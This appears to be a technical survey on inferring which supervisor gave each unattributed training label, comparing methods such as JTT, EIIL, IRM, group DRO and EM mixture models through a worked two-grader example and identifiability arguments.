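# Inferring Hidden Supervisors from Training Labels with No Record of Who Gave Them

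## Mixed labels, missing records and training environments

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from labeled examples, such as a photograph labeled with the kind of bird it shows, or a pair of chatbot answers labeled with which one is better. Each label comes from a *supervisor*, or labeler, which may be a person, another model, or a rule such as a list of banned words. Large datasets often mix labels from many supervisors without recording who gave which, and these labels are called *unattributed*.

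Missing names matter because supervisors have habits. One grader may favor long answers, another may mark anything confident as correct, and a model trained on the mixture learns these habits along with the task. Chance errors matter much less, because they tend to cancel out over many examples. A developer who had the names could compare the supervisors and train the model to ignore whatever changes from one to the next, but without them the developer must first infer the division from the data. Two methods come close to doing this. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) proposed EIIL, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed JTT. Both train a first model and then divide the examples by where its predictions differ from the labels. They were designed for other kinds of groups, such as birds photographed against unusual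 backgrounds, so the resulting groups might correspond to supervisors or might only collect examples that are hard or badly labeled.

To state the problem exactly, give each training example an input $x$, a label $y$ and a supervisor $s$ who supplied the label. There is usually also a correct label, $y^*$, which the supervisor may or may not have found. The probability $P(y \mid x, s)$ describes how a particular supervisor turns inputs into labels. The stored data contain only $x$ and $y$, so even an unlimited supply of them reveals no more than a blend:

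$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, s)$$

The chance that an input has a certain label is the average of the supervisors' chances of giving it that label, weighted by how often each supervisor handles such inputs.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the supervisor's identity *hidden context*, meaning information that affects the label but is not given to the model as input. They proved that when standard training on pairwise preferences uses such mixed labels, the learned scores rank each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers across all hidden contexts. The model's scores don't show that this average combines the preferences of different judges.

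Researchers often describe a single supervisor with a table of error rates. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses one table per annotator, which gives the probability of each label given each true answer. Such a table can represent an annotator who calls too many comparisons a tie, but not a grader who favors long answers, because it doesn't include length. That grader's errors, accepting long wrong answers and rejecting short correct ones, look like general unreliability in the table. Modeling habits that depend on the input requires the full $P(y \mid x, s)$.

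### Why the record goes missing

Some information about who gave each label is lost when datasets are published. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, found that datasets most commonly give one merged label per example, usually the majority vote. Some give the share of annotators behind each label, some give every individual label under an anonymous ID, and a few add facts about the annotators, such as age or gender. Comparing supervisors requires at least the anonymous IDs. The merged label can also misrepresent many of the annotators. In a set of 58,011 texts labeled for emotions, the majority vote on "disgust" had very low agreement with 27 of the 82 annotators.

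Preference data, which developers use to train chatbots, have the same gap. Anthropic's HH dataset came from about 115 annotators, but as *MixDPO* (2026) points out, the release has no annotator data for individual samples. HH also combines two sets of comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, so a developer who merges them loses track of which question the annotator was answering. According to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), the developers of major models nearly stopped reporting who their annotators were after 2022. Some datasets do include more detail about individual annotations. The makers of HelpSteer2 first released only the mean of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. MultiPref has identities for its 227 annotators, four of whom judged each comparison, and *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and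 Bonchi, 2026) counts it among the few public collections that do. Annotator information is sometimes missing because of privacy, as Creager and colleagues note, and sometimes because it is hard to get.

Many supervisors are now models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined "gold" labels from people working under a strict protocol with "silver" labels from language models. Sources like these can differ a great deal. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language-model judge's labels matched the original human choices 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Pooling the labels hides these differences. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, which has scores from GPT-4, and HelpSteer, which has averaged human scores. It found that even datasets with a published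 rough composition remained opaque at the level of individual samples.

One could try to identify the source afterwards. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) sets out the task of telling whether a batch of judgments came from a person or a language model. But this requires each source's judgments to have been kept together, and most pooled datasets lack that grouping.

### Learning the truth or copying the supervisor

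The model that learns from the labels is the *student*. Sometimes a developer wants the student to copy the supervisors, for instance to predict how those same people would rate something new. On matters of taste, there may be no correct label. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that annotators disagree on more than 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. They argue that developers should preserve the other disagreements. The difficulty arises when a correct answer exists and the supervisors' labels only partly reflect it.

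*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the problem to the standard preference model's assumption that all annotators share the same preferences. Under that assumption, every label counts as evidence of quality, even if it came from an annotator's habit. Training can even strengthen the habit. Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset in which simulated annotators favored answers signed with certain names. Between two equally good answers, an annotator with the average bias would pick the one with the favored signature about 73% of the time. They then trained a language model on these labels with direct preference optimization, a common method that raises the probability of preferred answers. The model started with no preference between the signatures and ended up giving the favored one a probability of 0.96.

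The more capable a student model is, the more accuracy it can lose by copying its supervisor's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models that outperform them. They call it *weak-to-strong generalization* when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because a student that reproduces every label, errors included, has the lowest training loss. Burns and colleagues hope the strong model already has a good internal representation of the task, so that the labels need only bring it out. They also observe that a weak model's errors depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than errors scattered uniformly at random.

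### Three training objectives

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training. It picks the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over all $n$ examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting $f(x_i)$ when the given label is $y_i$. Neither the correct label nor the supervisor appears in the formula. Any feature that helps predict the given labels lowers the loss, even if it isn't what makes them correct. Such a feature is a *shortcut*, which papers often call a spurious feature.

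*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) replaces the overall average with the average of whichever group fares worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Group DRO computes the average loss separately within each group $g$, which has $n_g$ examples, and chooses the model that makes the largest of these averages as small as possible. This requires a group label $g_i$ for every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the predefined group where the model does worst.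 Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, provided training stopped early. A network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so minimizing the largest group loss barely changes the model.

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) needs the training data divided into *environments*, subsets that are each treated as one condition. The relation worth learning should stay the same across environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the task is identical but the vocabulary differs. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method, describes photographs of cows from two countries, with 80% on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but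 its strength varies, which suggests that grass is a shortcut.

IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$ on top of it. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \; \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

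So the total loss should be small, and the same classifier has to be the best possible one in every environment separately. For the usual loss functions this amounts to a condition on the features:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2]$$

For any feature value $h$, the expected label must be the same in both environments. Solving the problem exactly is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They multiply the model's outputs by a dummy number fixed at 1 and measure how sensitive the loss in each environment is to small changes in that number. If scaling the outputs up or down would reduce the loss in an environment, the model is not optimal for that environment, and the penalty grows.

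A small numerical example in the same paper shows that, of the objectives compared, only the one requiring a constant relation across environments selects the cause of $Y$. In the example, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in every environment, while predicting it from $X_2$ alone gives about 0.95 in one training environment and 0.98 in the other. ERM on the pooled data, using both variables, puts over nine tenths of the weight on $X_2$ because it is the less noisy predictor. Minimizing the worst environment's loss also favors $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses, and every such average favors $X_2$.

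All of this depends on how the training data is divided into environments, because IRM cannot reject a shortcut that is equally strong in every environment. Grunenwald and colleagues planted shortcuts in three text datasets and made two environments in which the shortcut's strength differed. When the shortcut reversed at test time, IRM beat ERM in all nine of their configurations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on ordinary data. They also cite earlier work on sentence pairs in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and did better when the environments were built to differ in a known bias.

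### Supervisors as environments

Supervisor identity looks like a good candidate for $e$. Graders A and B have different habits but do the same task, so the correct answer to a question does not depend on which of them reads it. If a developer assigns examples to them at random, their inputs are also alike, so any systematic difference in the labels comes from the graders.

Researchers have used the idea with annotators they could identify. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation*, treated each annotator as a separate domain, assuming that each labels consistently according to their own understanding of the task. *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (2022) looks for features whose correlation with emotion labels keeps the same pattern across annotation environments, and drops environments that look like outliers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the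 Annotator?* (2019) uses a related check, which holds out every example one annotator created, trains a model on the others' examples, and tests whether it still performs well on the held-out ones.

IRM fits this problem imperfectly even with complete records. Suppose one supervisor labels correct answers "correct" 95% of the time and another does so 70% of the time. The expected label then differs between them even though the feature is the truth itself, so the IRM condition, taken literally, rules out truth as well as the shortcut. The problem is milder with numerical labels, because extra noise around the right value doesn't change the average. The penalty version of IRM tolerates small gaps of this kind but will presumably work poorly with large ones. Group DRO has a different weakness, because a careless supervisor's labels produce a high loss under any model. Arjovsky and colleagues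 warn that noisy environments can dominate a worst-case objective unless one subtracts a suitable baseline from each.

### Why a model and a label disagree

Without records, the main clue is disagreement between a trained model and the labels. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers in their five datasets with an independent reward model, which is a model that rates answers. In four of the datasets, it preferred the answer labeled as rejected in 20 to 30% of the pairs. Such a disagreement can have four causes.

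A supervisor may have a *systematic habit*, such as favoring long answers, and would give the same sort of label again on similar inputs.

The example may be *hard*, so that even a competent supervisor or model is likely to get it wrong. Djuhera and colleagues suspect that some of their mismatches involve two nearly identical answers. They found fewer mismatches in a dataset of code, perhaps because syntax errors are easy to spot.

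The label may be a *random slip*, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button. These slips follow no pattern. Xu and colleagues class misread instructions with sloppiness as annotation error, but misreading an instruction produces repeated errors that look like a habit in the data.

Or the input may belong to a *rare kind* that the model has seen too seldom to learn, in which case the label can be correct. Liu and colleagues found a probable case in Waterbirds. Waterbirds on water were more than twice as common among the first model's errors as in the training data, even though their background matched their label. They attributed this to the label "waterbird" being uncommon, at 23% of the images.

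Of the four causes, only the habit carries information about who gave the label. The four can't be told apart from a single stored example, because each produces a label that the model did not predict. They also overlap, since a grader who cannot follow a difficult proof may well judge it by its length.

Liu and colleagues use three quantities to judge how well an inferred group $E$ captures a true group $G$. *Precision* is the fraction of $E$ that belongs to $G$. *Recall* is the fraction of $G$ that ends up in $E$. *Enrichment* is precision divided by $G$'s share of the whole training set, or how many times as common $G$ is in $E$ as it is overall. If 100 of 10,000 examples belong to $G$, and an inferred group of 500 contains 80 of them, recall is 80% and enrichment is 16, but precision is only 16%. The maximum possible enrichment falls as $G$ becomes more common, and is only 2 for a supervisor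 who gave half of all the labels.

### An example with two supervisors

A small invented example lets readers follow the methods by hand. There are 1,000 answers to judge, each long or short and each in fact correct or incorrect. In 500 of them, the long answers are correct and the short ones are incorrect. In the other 500, the reverse is true.

Supervisor A judges whether answers are correct and is right 90% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random. Supervisor B marks every long answer correct and every short one incorrect. A fair coin decides which supervisor labels each answer. The stored data contain the 1,000 answers and their labels, but no record of the coin tosses.

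Real graders, and the models that learn from them, can have a weaker form of B's habit. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models for it using mathematics questions, whose answers can be shortened or padded while staying correct, and checks whether wordiness alone leads a model to prefer an incorrect answer. That test needs an answer key, but the student in the example has only labels, half from A and half from B.

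## How a first model's errors become a partition

In the two-supervisor example, A and B often give different labels to the same kind of answer, so no model can match every label from the answers alone. A model trained on the mixture will tend to predict the more common label for each kind of answer, and some of the stored labels will differ from its predictions. JTT and EIIL build their groups from these differences.

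### Just Train Twice

JTT is the simpler method. Liu and colleagues first train a *reference model*, whose errors determine the groups, and then train a second model on reweighted data:

1. Train the reference model $\tilde f$ on all the data by ERM, stopping after $T$ steps.
2. Collect the *error set* $E$, which contains the training examples whose given label the reference model does not predict.
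3. Make a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the student on this new set by ERM.

The last two steps amount to minimizing a weighted loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(f(x), y) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(f(x), y)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary training, and a larger $\lambda$ gives the reference model's errors more influence over the student.

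The reference model has to stop training early because a large network can eventually memorize its training labels, which would leave the error set empty. Early stopping also helps if the model has learned little beyond a shortcut by then. On Waterbirds, a briefly trained model relies heavily on the background, so it misclassifies many waterbirds on land. JTT worked best there when the reference model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, or passes through the data. The student's worst-group accuracy fell when that number was much smaller or larger.

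Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. So JTT needs some group labels, though far fewer than group DRO. With unattributed labels, the equivalent would be a small set of examples for which the developer knows the supervisor or the correct answer.

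### The error set when there are two supervisors

Suppose the reference model can detect both length and correctness, and predicts the more common label for each kind of answer. Length and correctness imply the same label for half of the answers and different labels for the other half.

When B gives half the labels, each supervisor labels 250 answers in each half of the data. A gives 225 true labels and 25 false ones in each half. B's labels are all true in the half where length and correctness agree, and all false in the half where they clash. False labels therefore outnumber true ones by 275 to 225 in the clashing half. They also match the answer's length, so the reference model follows length throughout. The training labels it fails to match are A's 225 true labels from the clashing half and A's 25 false labels from the other half.

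Now suppose B gives only 40% of the labels. In each half of the data, A labels 300 answers and B labels 200. The clashing half now has 270 true labels, all from A, and 230 false ones, 200 from B and 30 from A's slips. The reference model follows the truth, so its errors are those 230 false labels plus A's 30 slips in the other half.

| | B gives 50% of labels | B gives 40% of labels |
|---|---|---|
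| Reference model follows | length | truth |
| Size of error set | 250 | 260 |
| Labels from A in error set | 250 | 60 |
| Labels from B in error set | 0 | 200 |
| True labels in error set | 225 | 0 |
| Student follows, with $\lambda = 5$ | truth | length |

In the last row, JTT counts every error five times. With B at 50%, the 225 true labels in the clashing half count as 1,125 and outweigh the 275 false ones. In the other half, A's 25 slips count as only 125 against 475 true labels, so the student predicts the truth everywhere. With B at 40%, the 230 false labels in the clashing half count as 1,150 against 270 true ones, and the student follows length. Ordinary training would have made the student follow the truth, so JTT makes the result worse in this case.

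The switch happens when B's share passes four ninths (about 44%). A developer without records can't tell whether B's share is above or below that threshold, and the size of the error set barely changes when B's share crosses it. A few answers with known correct labels would be enough for the developer to see that $\lambda = 1$ gives the better student when B's share is 40%.

Too large a weight also causes errors. With B at 50% and $\lambda$ above 19, A's 25 slips outweigh the 475 true labels in the half where length and correctness agree. The student then contradicts the length rule everywhere and marks long correct answers as incorrect.

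When B gives 50% of the labels, the error set has perfect precision for A and an enrichment of 2, the highest possible. When B gives 40%, the error set has 77% precision for B and an enrichment of 1.9, out of a possible 2.5. Recall is 50% for A in the first case and 50% for B in the second, because a reference model that follows one supervisor's rule also predicts half of the other's labels. B's rule gives the correct label for half of all answers, and A's labels match the answer's length half the time.

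The example also suggests why JTT computes the error set only once. With B at 50%, the error set of the student that follows the truth would be the 300 false labels. Upweighting those by 5 would push the next model back toward relying on length. Liu and colleagues found that updating the error set often during the second round of training hurt worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, though they left the reason open.

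### EIIL and the IRM penalty

EIIL turns the search for groups into an optimization problem. IRM takes the environments as fixed and changes the model until the penalty is small. EIIL takes the model as fixed and changes the environments until the penalty is large. Creager and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde f$, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1, for how far it belongs to environment 1. The remainder, $1 - q_i$, is how far it belongs to environment 2. Start from random values and adjust them to maximize the IRM penalty.
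3. Place each example in environment 1 with probability $q_i$ and otherwise in environment 2. Then train a new model from scratch on these environments, using IRM or group DRO.

For a model that gives each input a single score, the second step solves

$$\max_q \; \sum_{e=1}^{2} \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e)\, g_i \right|, \qquad g_i = \left. \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\, \ell\big(w \tilde f(x_i), y_i\big) \right|_{w=1}$$

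where $q_i(1) = q_i$ and $q_i(2) = 1 - q_i$. The dummy number $w$ is the one IRM uses, and $g_i$ measures how the loss on example $i$ changes when the model's scores grow slightly. There is one adjustable $q_i$ per training example. For a dataset of 50,000 colored digits, Creager and colleagues optimized 50,000 such numbers for 10,000 steps. They also tried training the model and the assignments together, but found no benefit.

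This objective has a simple solution when labels are yes or no. Larger scores make the model more confident, which lowers the loss where its prediction matches the given label and raises it elsewhere. So $g_i$ is negative for examples the model predicts correctly and positive for its errors. These contributions partly cancel in an environment that contains both kinds, so the total is largest when one environment contains all the errors and the other contains everything else, the same division JTT makes.

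The match is exact only for the formula above, which divides both environments' sums by the same $n$. Dividing each sum by the size of its own environment can favor other splits, and so can having more than two classes. The optimization may also stop short of the best solution. But in the basic case, EIIL's optimization provides no more information about supervisors than JTT's list of errors.

### When the partition exposes a shortcut

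Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 describes the case in which this division works best. Suppose each input has a reliable feature $v$ and a shortcut $z$, and that both $z$ and the label $y$ are either 0 or 1. If the reference model relies only on $z$, then these environments violate the IRM condition as much as possible:

$$e_1 = \{\text{examples with } y = z\}, \qquad e_2 = \{\text{examples with } y \neq z\}$$

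Conversely, if the environments differ in how often $y$ agrees with $z$, a model that relies only on $z$ violates the condition most.

The proof for this split compares the average labels that the IRM condition requires to be equal. For examples with $z = 1$, the average label is 1 in $e_1$, where every label equals $z$, and 0 in $e_2$. For $z = 0$, the average is 0 in $e_1$ and 1 in $e_2$. The gap is therefore 1 for every example, which is the largest possible gap for labels between 0 and 1.

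Inferred environments can differ from each other more than the original ones do. In the colored digits that Arjovsky and colleagues used to test IRM, color matches the label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. A model that uses only color has a gap of 0.1 between these environments. Dividing the images by whether color matches the label increases the gap to 1. Creager and colleagues found that IRM did slightly better with the inferred environments than with the original ones.

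But the proposition assumes a reference model that relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues found that a Waterbirds reference model worked better after one epoch than after longer training, probably because it learned the background first. They also varied the number of wrong labels in the colored digits. When many labels were wrong, color predicted the given label better than shape did, so the reference model used color and EIIL worked well. When few were wrong, the reference model used shape and EIIL did poorly. Creager (2023) explains in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* that EIIL offers no "free lunch," because instead of the environment labels that standard methods need, it needs a reference model with the right weakness.

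The same reversal occurs in the example with supervisors A and B. Suppose the answers are evenly divided among the four combinations of length and correctness. When B gives 50% of the labels, EIIL puts the 750 labels that match length in one environment and the other 250 in a second. Long answers are always labeled "correct" in the large environment and never in the small one. Correct answers are labeled "correct" 63% of the time in the large environment and 90% in the small one. The gap between environments is 1 for length and 0.27 for correctness, so training for invariance pushes the student away from length.

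With B at 40%, the environments separate labels that match the truth from labels that don't. The gap between environments is then 1 for correctness and 0.25 for length, so requiring invariance pushes the student away from the truth more strongly than away from the length shortcut.

EIIL's environments separate the shortcut from the truth much more clearly than dividing the 50% data by the true supervisors would, even though they put half of A's labels together with B's. A labels long answers "correct" half the time and B always does, a gap of 0.5. A labels correct answers "correct" 90% of the time and B does so half the time, a gap of 0.4. A partition can therefore be useful for training without accurately recording who gave which label, so a better student isn't enough to show that the method has found the supervisors.

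### Sorting by label within confidence bins

Creager and colleagues also describe a faster version that doesn't optimize a number for each example. It puts examples into bins according to the reference model's confidence, so that all the examples in a bin have nearly the same score. Then it divides each bin between the two environments to make their average labels as different as possible. For bin $b$, the quantity to maximize is

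$$\Delta_b = \big( \mathbb{E}[y \mid b, e_1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid b, e_2] \big)^2$$

An easy solution is to put every example labeled 1 in the first environment and every example labeled 0 in the second. The averages are then 1 and 0, so $\Delta_b$ reaches its maximum of 1. Creager and colleagues proved that this assignment also maximizes a binned form of the IRM penalty.

But because the difference is squared, swapping the two environments within a bin leaves $\Delta_b$ unchanged, and each bin can be swapped independently. With $k$ bins that each contain both labels, $2^{k-1}$ different partitions share the maximum score, counting partitions that differ only in which environment is called the first as one. Creager and colleagues note that several optimal solutions exist, and these can mean very different things.

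If the reference model is very confident, its predictions fall into just two bins, "almost certainly 1" and "almost certainly 0." The errors are the examples labeled 0 in the first bin and those labeled 1 in the second, so sorting each bin by label separates errors from correct predictions. Putting the errors from both bins in the same environment gives a split by error, as in JTT, while putting the examples labeled 1 from both bins in the same environment gives a split by label. Both splits have the maximum score.

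Whether we split by error or by label makes a large difference to supervisor match. Suppose B gives 50% of the labels and the reference model uses only length, so it has one bin for long answers and one for short. In the split by error, one environment contains 250 labels from A and none from B. In the split by label, each environment contains 250 labels from each supervisor, so knowing the environment doesn't help identify who gave a label. If the model also detects correctness, there are four bins and eight equally good partitions.

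Creager and colleagues applied the binned version to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, and found that it consistently split the data by error. They then split by error directly, selecting the reference model by its effect on worst-group validation accuracy. The selected model gave every comment the same prediction, so its errors were all the comments with the other label. The inferred environments were therefore the two classes. The final model still had better worst-group accuracy than ERM.

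### Other signals of disagreement

Some methods measure how strongly a model disagrees with a label. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time. The first network is meant to learn the shortcut, and its loss on each example is

$$\frac{1 - p_y^{\,a}}{a}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability it assigns to the given label and $a$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual cross-entropy loss, this multiplies each example's influence on training by $p_y^{\,a}$. If $a = 0.5$, an example with $p_y = 0.81$ keeps 90% of its usual influence, but an example with $p_y = 0.04$ keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on the patterns it learned first. The second network trains on the same examples with weights

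$$W = \frac{\text{loss of first network}}{\text{loss of first network} + \text{loss of second network}}$$

If an example's cross-entropy loss is 2 for the first network and 0.5 for the second, its weight is 0.8. Examples on which the first network has a low loss get small weights.

Nam and colleagues based their method on the order in which networks learn. In their experiments, a shortcut lowered accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the task. They trained a network to recognize digits in images where color nearly always matched the digit. On test images without that link, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 96% for a network trained on images without the link. When they made color the target and the digit the potential shortcut, accuracy stayed near 100%.

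With mixed supervisors, the method could backfire for the same reason. If correctness is easier to learn than B's habit, the first network will learn correctness and fail on B's false labels, which then get large weights in the second network's training. Random slips can also get large weights. Nam and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks learn common patterns before they fit randomly wrong labels.

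*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) proposes GEORGE, which uses another signal, a model's internal features, to look for unlabeled subclasses, such as skin lesions with and without a brightly colored patch. GEORGE trains a model by ERM, clusters the model's features separately within each class, and runs group DRO on the clusters. It chooses the number of clusters automatically and looks for small clusters inside large ones, because standard clustering often missed the rare subclasses.

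Sohoni and colleagues argue that this should find the groups that matter, because if the model does worse on one subclass than another, their features must differ at least somewhat. Clustering can't separate subclasses with identical features, but the model must perform equally well on those. The argument assumes that each subclass belongs to a single class. However, each supervisor gives both labels, and two supervisors can label the same answer differently. GEORGE's clusters would describe kinds of answers, though the labels in some clusters might still come mostly from one supervisor. With B at 50%, for example, B gave 91% of the "correct" labels on long incorrect answers.

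*ProME* avoids a separate reference model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, take the environments from the model they are training, after a warm-up period. They average the features of each class to get a typical direction, or prototype, $\mu_0$ or $\mu_1$. Each example then gets a margin, which compares its features $\phi(x)$ with the prototypes of the given label and the other label:

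$$s(x, y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y})$$

The half of the data with the lowest margins becomes one environment, and the rest becomes the other. Wang and colleagues proved that the low-margin half contains every example whose label conflicts with the shortcut, provided that the model has learned the shortcut, other variation in the features is small enough, and the conflicting examples make up no more than half the data.

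The margin is negative exactly when the model's prototype classifier contradicts the given label. If errors make up less than half the data, the low-margin environment contains all of them, plus the correctly classified examples with the smallest margins. Splitting at the median keeps both environments from being tiny, but it also limits precision. In Waterbirds, the bird and the background conflict in only 240 of the 4,795 training images, so these images can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half.

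### Modeling the supervisors directly

To infer who gave each label, a statistician would probably start with a mixture model. If inputs are assigned to supervisors at random, the distribution of stored labels depends only on each supervisor's share of the labels, $\pi_k$, and the probability $p_k(y \mid x)$ that supervisor $k$ gives label $y$ to input $x$. *Expectation-maximization* (EM) estimates both by starting from a guess and repeating two steps.

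The expectation step computes the probability that each supervisor gave each label, based on the current estimates:

$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The maximization step sets $\pi_k$ to the average of $r_{ik}$ over all examples. It then refits each supervisor's model $p_k$, weighting each example by $r_{ik}$. The expectation and maximization steps repeat until the estimates converge.

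Suppose EM had the correct description of both supervisors, with B at 50%. The 250 labels that contradict length must come from A, because B never contradicts length. The 275 length-matching labels in the clashing half each have a 91% chance of coming from B. For the remaining 475 labels, which match both length and the truth, the chance is only 53%. Choosing the more likely supervisor for each label gives the same division as the error set, but nearly half of these choices are close to guesses.

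The advantage is clearer when B's share is 40%. The labels that contradict length still certainly come from A, and the length-matching labels in the clashing half have an 87% chance of coming from B. The groups keep the same meaning, whereas the error set changes from A's labels to mostly B's. But these figures depend on knowing each supervisor's habits and share. EM would have to estimate those from the same 1,000 labels, and different starting guesses could lead it to infer different supervisors.

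EIIL chooses $q_i$ to make the reference model violate the IRM condition. $q_i$ doesn't come from any model of how a supervisor labels, although it looks like one of these probabilities and Creager and colleagues call it a posterior (a probability updated on data) in their pseudocode. EIIL would therefore find two environments even if A had given every label. The reference model would follow the truth, A's 100 slips would form one environment, and the gap would still be 1. A mixture model, by contrast, has a parameter for the second supervisor's share, which could in principle be zero.

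Two other environment-inference methods come closer to a mixture of supervisors. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (HRM; Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) addresses data merged from several sources without source labels. HRM uses EM to fit a mixture in which each cluster has its own model for predicting the label, and it assigns examples to clusters with a formula of the same form as the expectation step above. It alternates between clustering the examples and selecting features that predict the label consistently across clusters. After each selection, it clusters again using only the unstable features. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the approach beyond raw input features, so it can handle data such as images.

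HRM looks for environments that expose shortcuts, and these need not be the original sources. Its motivating example uses photographs of cats and dogs from two sources. Water in the background indicates a cat 90% of the time in both, while the photographer's signature indicates a cat in one source and a dog in the other. Comparing the sources rules out the signature but leaves the background looking reliable. Showing that the background is a shortcut requires splitting each source further, so a perfect record of the sources would not be enough.

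HRM's focus on unstable features makes it less suitable for identifying supervisors. In the example with B at 50%, suppose HRM has identified correctness as the stable feature and now clusters by length alone. A's labels are unrelated to length, so in A's cluster a label is equally likely to match length or not. Every label that matches length then has a 67% chance of coming from B, whether or not the label is correct. This merges the 91% and 53% groups, and choosing the likelier cluster for each label gives the error set again.

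Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, replace HRM's clusters with one neural network that has several outputs, or heads. Their method, EDNIL, assigns each example mainly to the head that best predicts its label:

$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp(-\ell_e(x, y)/\tau)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(-\ell_{e'}(x, y)/\tau)}$$

Here $\ell_e$ is the loss of head $e$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the assignments concentrate on the head with the lowest loss. With cross-entropy loss and $\tau = 1$, computing these assignments is the expectation step for supervisors with equal shares. EDNIL also penalizes environments that depend on the label alone, which discourages the split by label that the binned version of EIIL allows.

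Another of EDNIL's penalties makes supervisors harder to find. It discourages differences in the current invariant model's average loss between environments, so that the stable features relate to the label in the same way in each one. But supervisors often differ in accuracy. A student that always predicted the truth would disagree with 10% of A's labels and 50% of B's, so this penalty would discourage separating A's labels from B's.

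## Theory: why unattributed labels do not settle the question

EIIL and JTT work when the reference model makes the right kind of mistake, and a developer without records can't easily tell whether it has. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that neither more data nor a better algorithm can fix this, because two different processes can produce exactly the same inputs and labels, and the shortcut in one can be the feature worth learning in the other. Statisticians call something *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data determines it. The right feature isn't identifiable from inputs and labels alone, and the same kind of argument applies to the supervisors.

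### Two explanations for the same data

Lin and colleagues' example has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label $Y$. All three are either 0 or 1, and $Y$ takes each value half the time. The data come from two equally large environments, but nobody recorded which example came from which. The pooled data look like this:

| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
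| Only $X_1$ | 11.25% |
| Only $X_2$ | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Overall, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time.

In the first explanation, $X_1$ comes first and the label copies it 75% of the time in both environments. $X_2$ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so $X_1$ is the stable feature and $X_2$ is the shortcut. In the second explanation, $X_2$ comes first and the label copies it 85% of the time in both environments. $X_1$ then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, so the roles are reversed.

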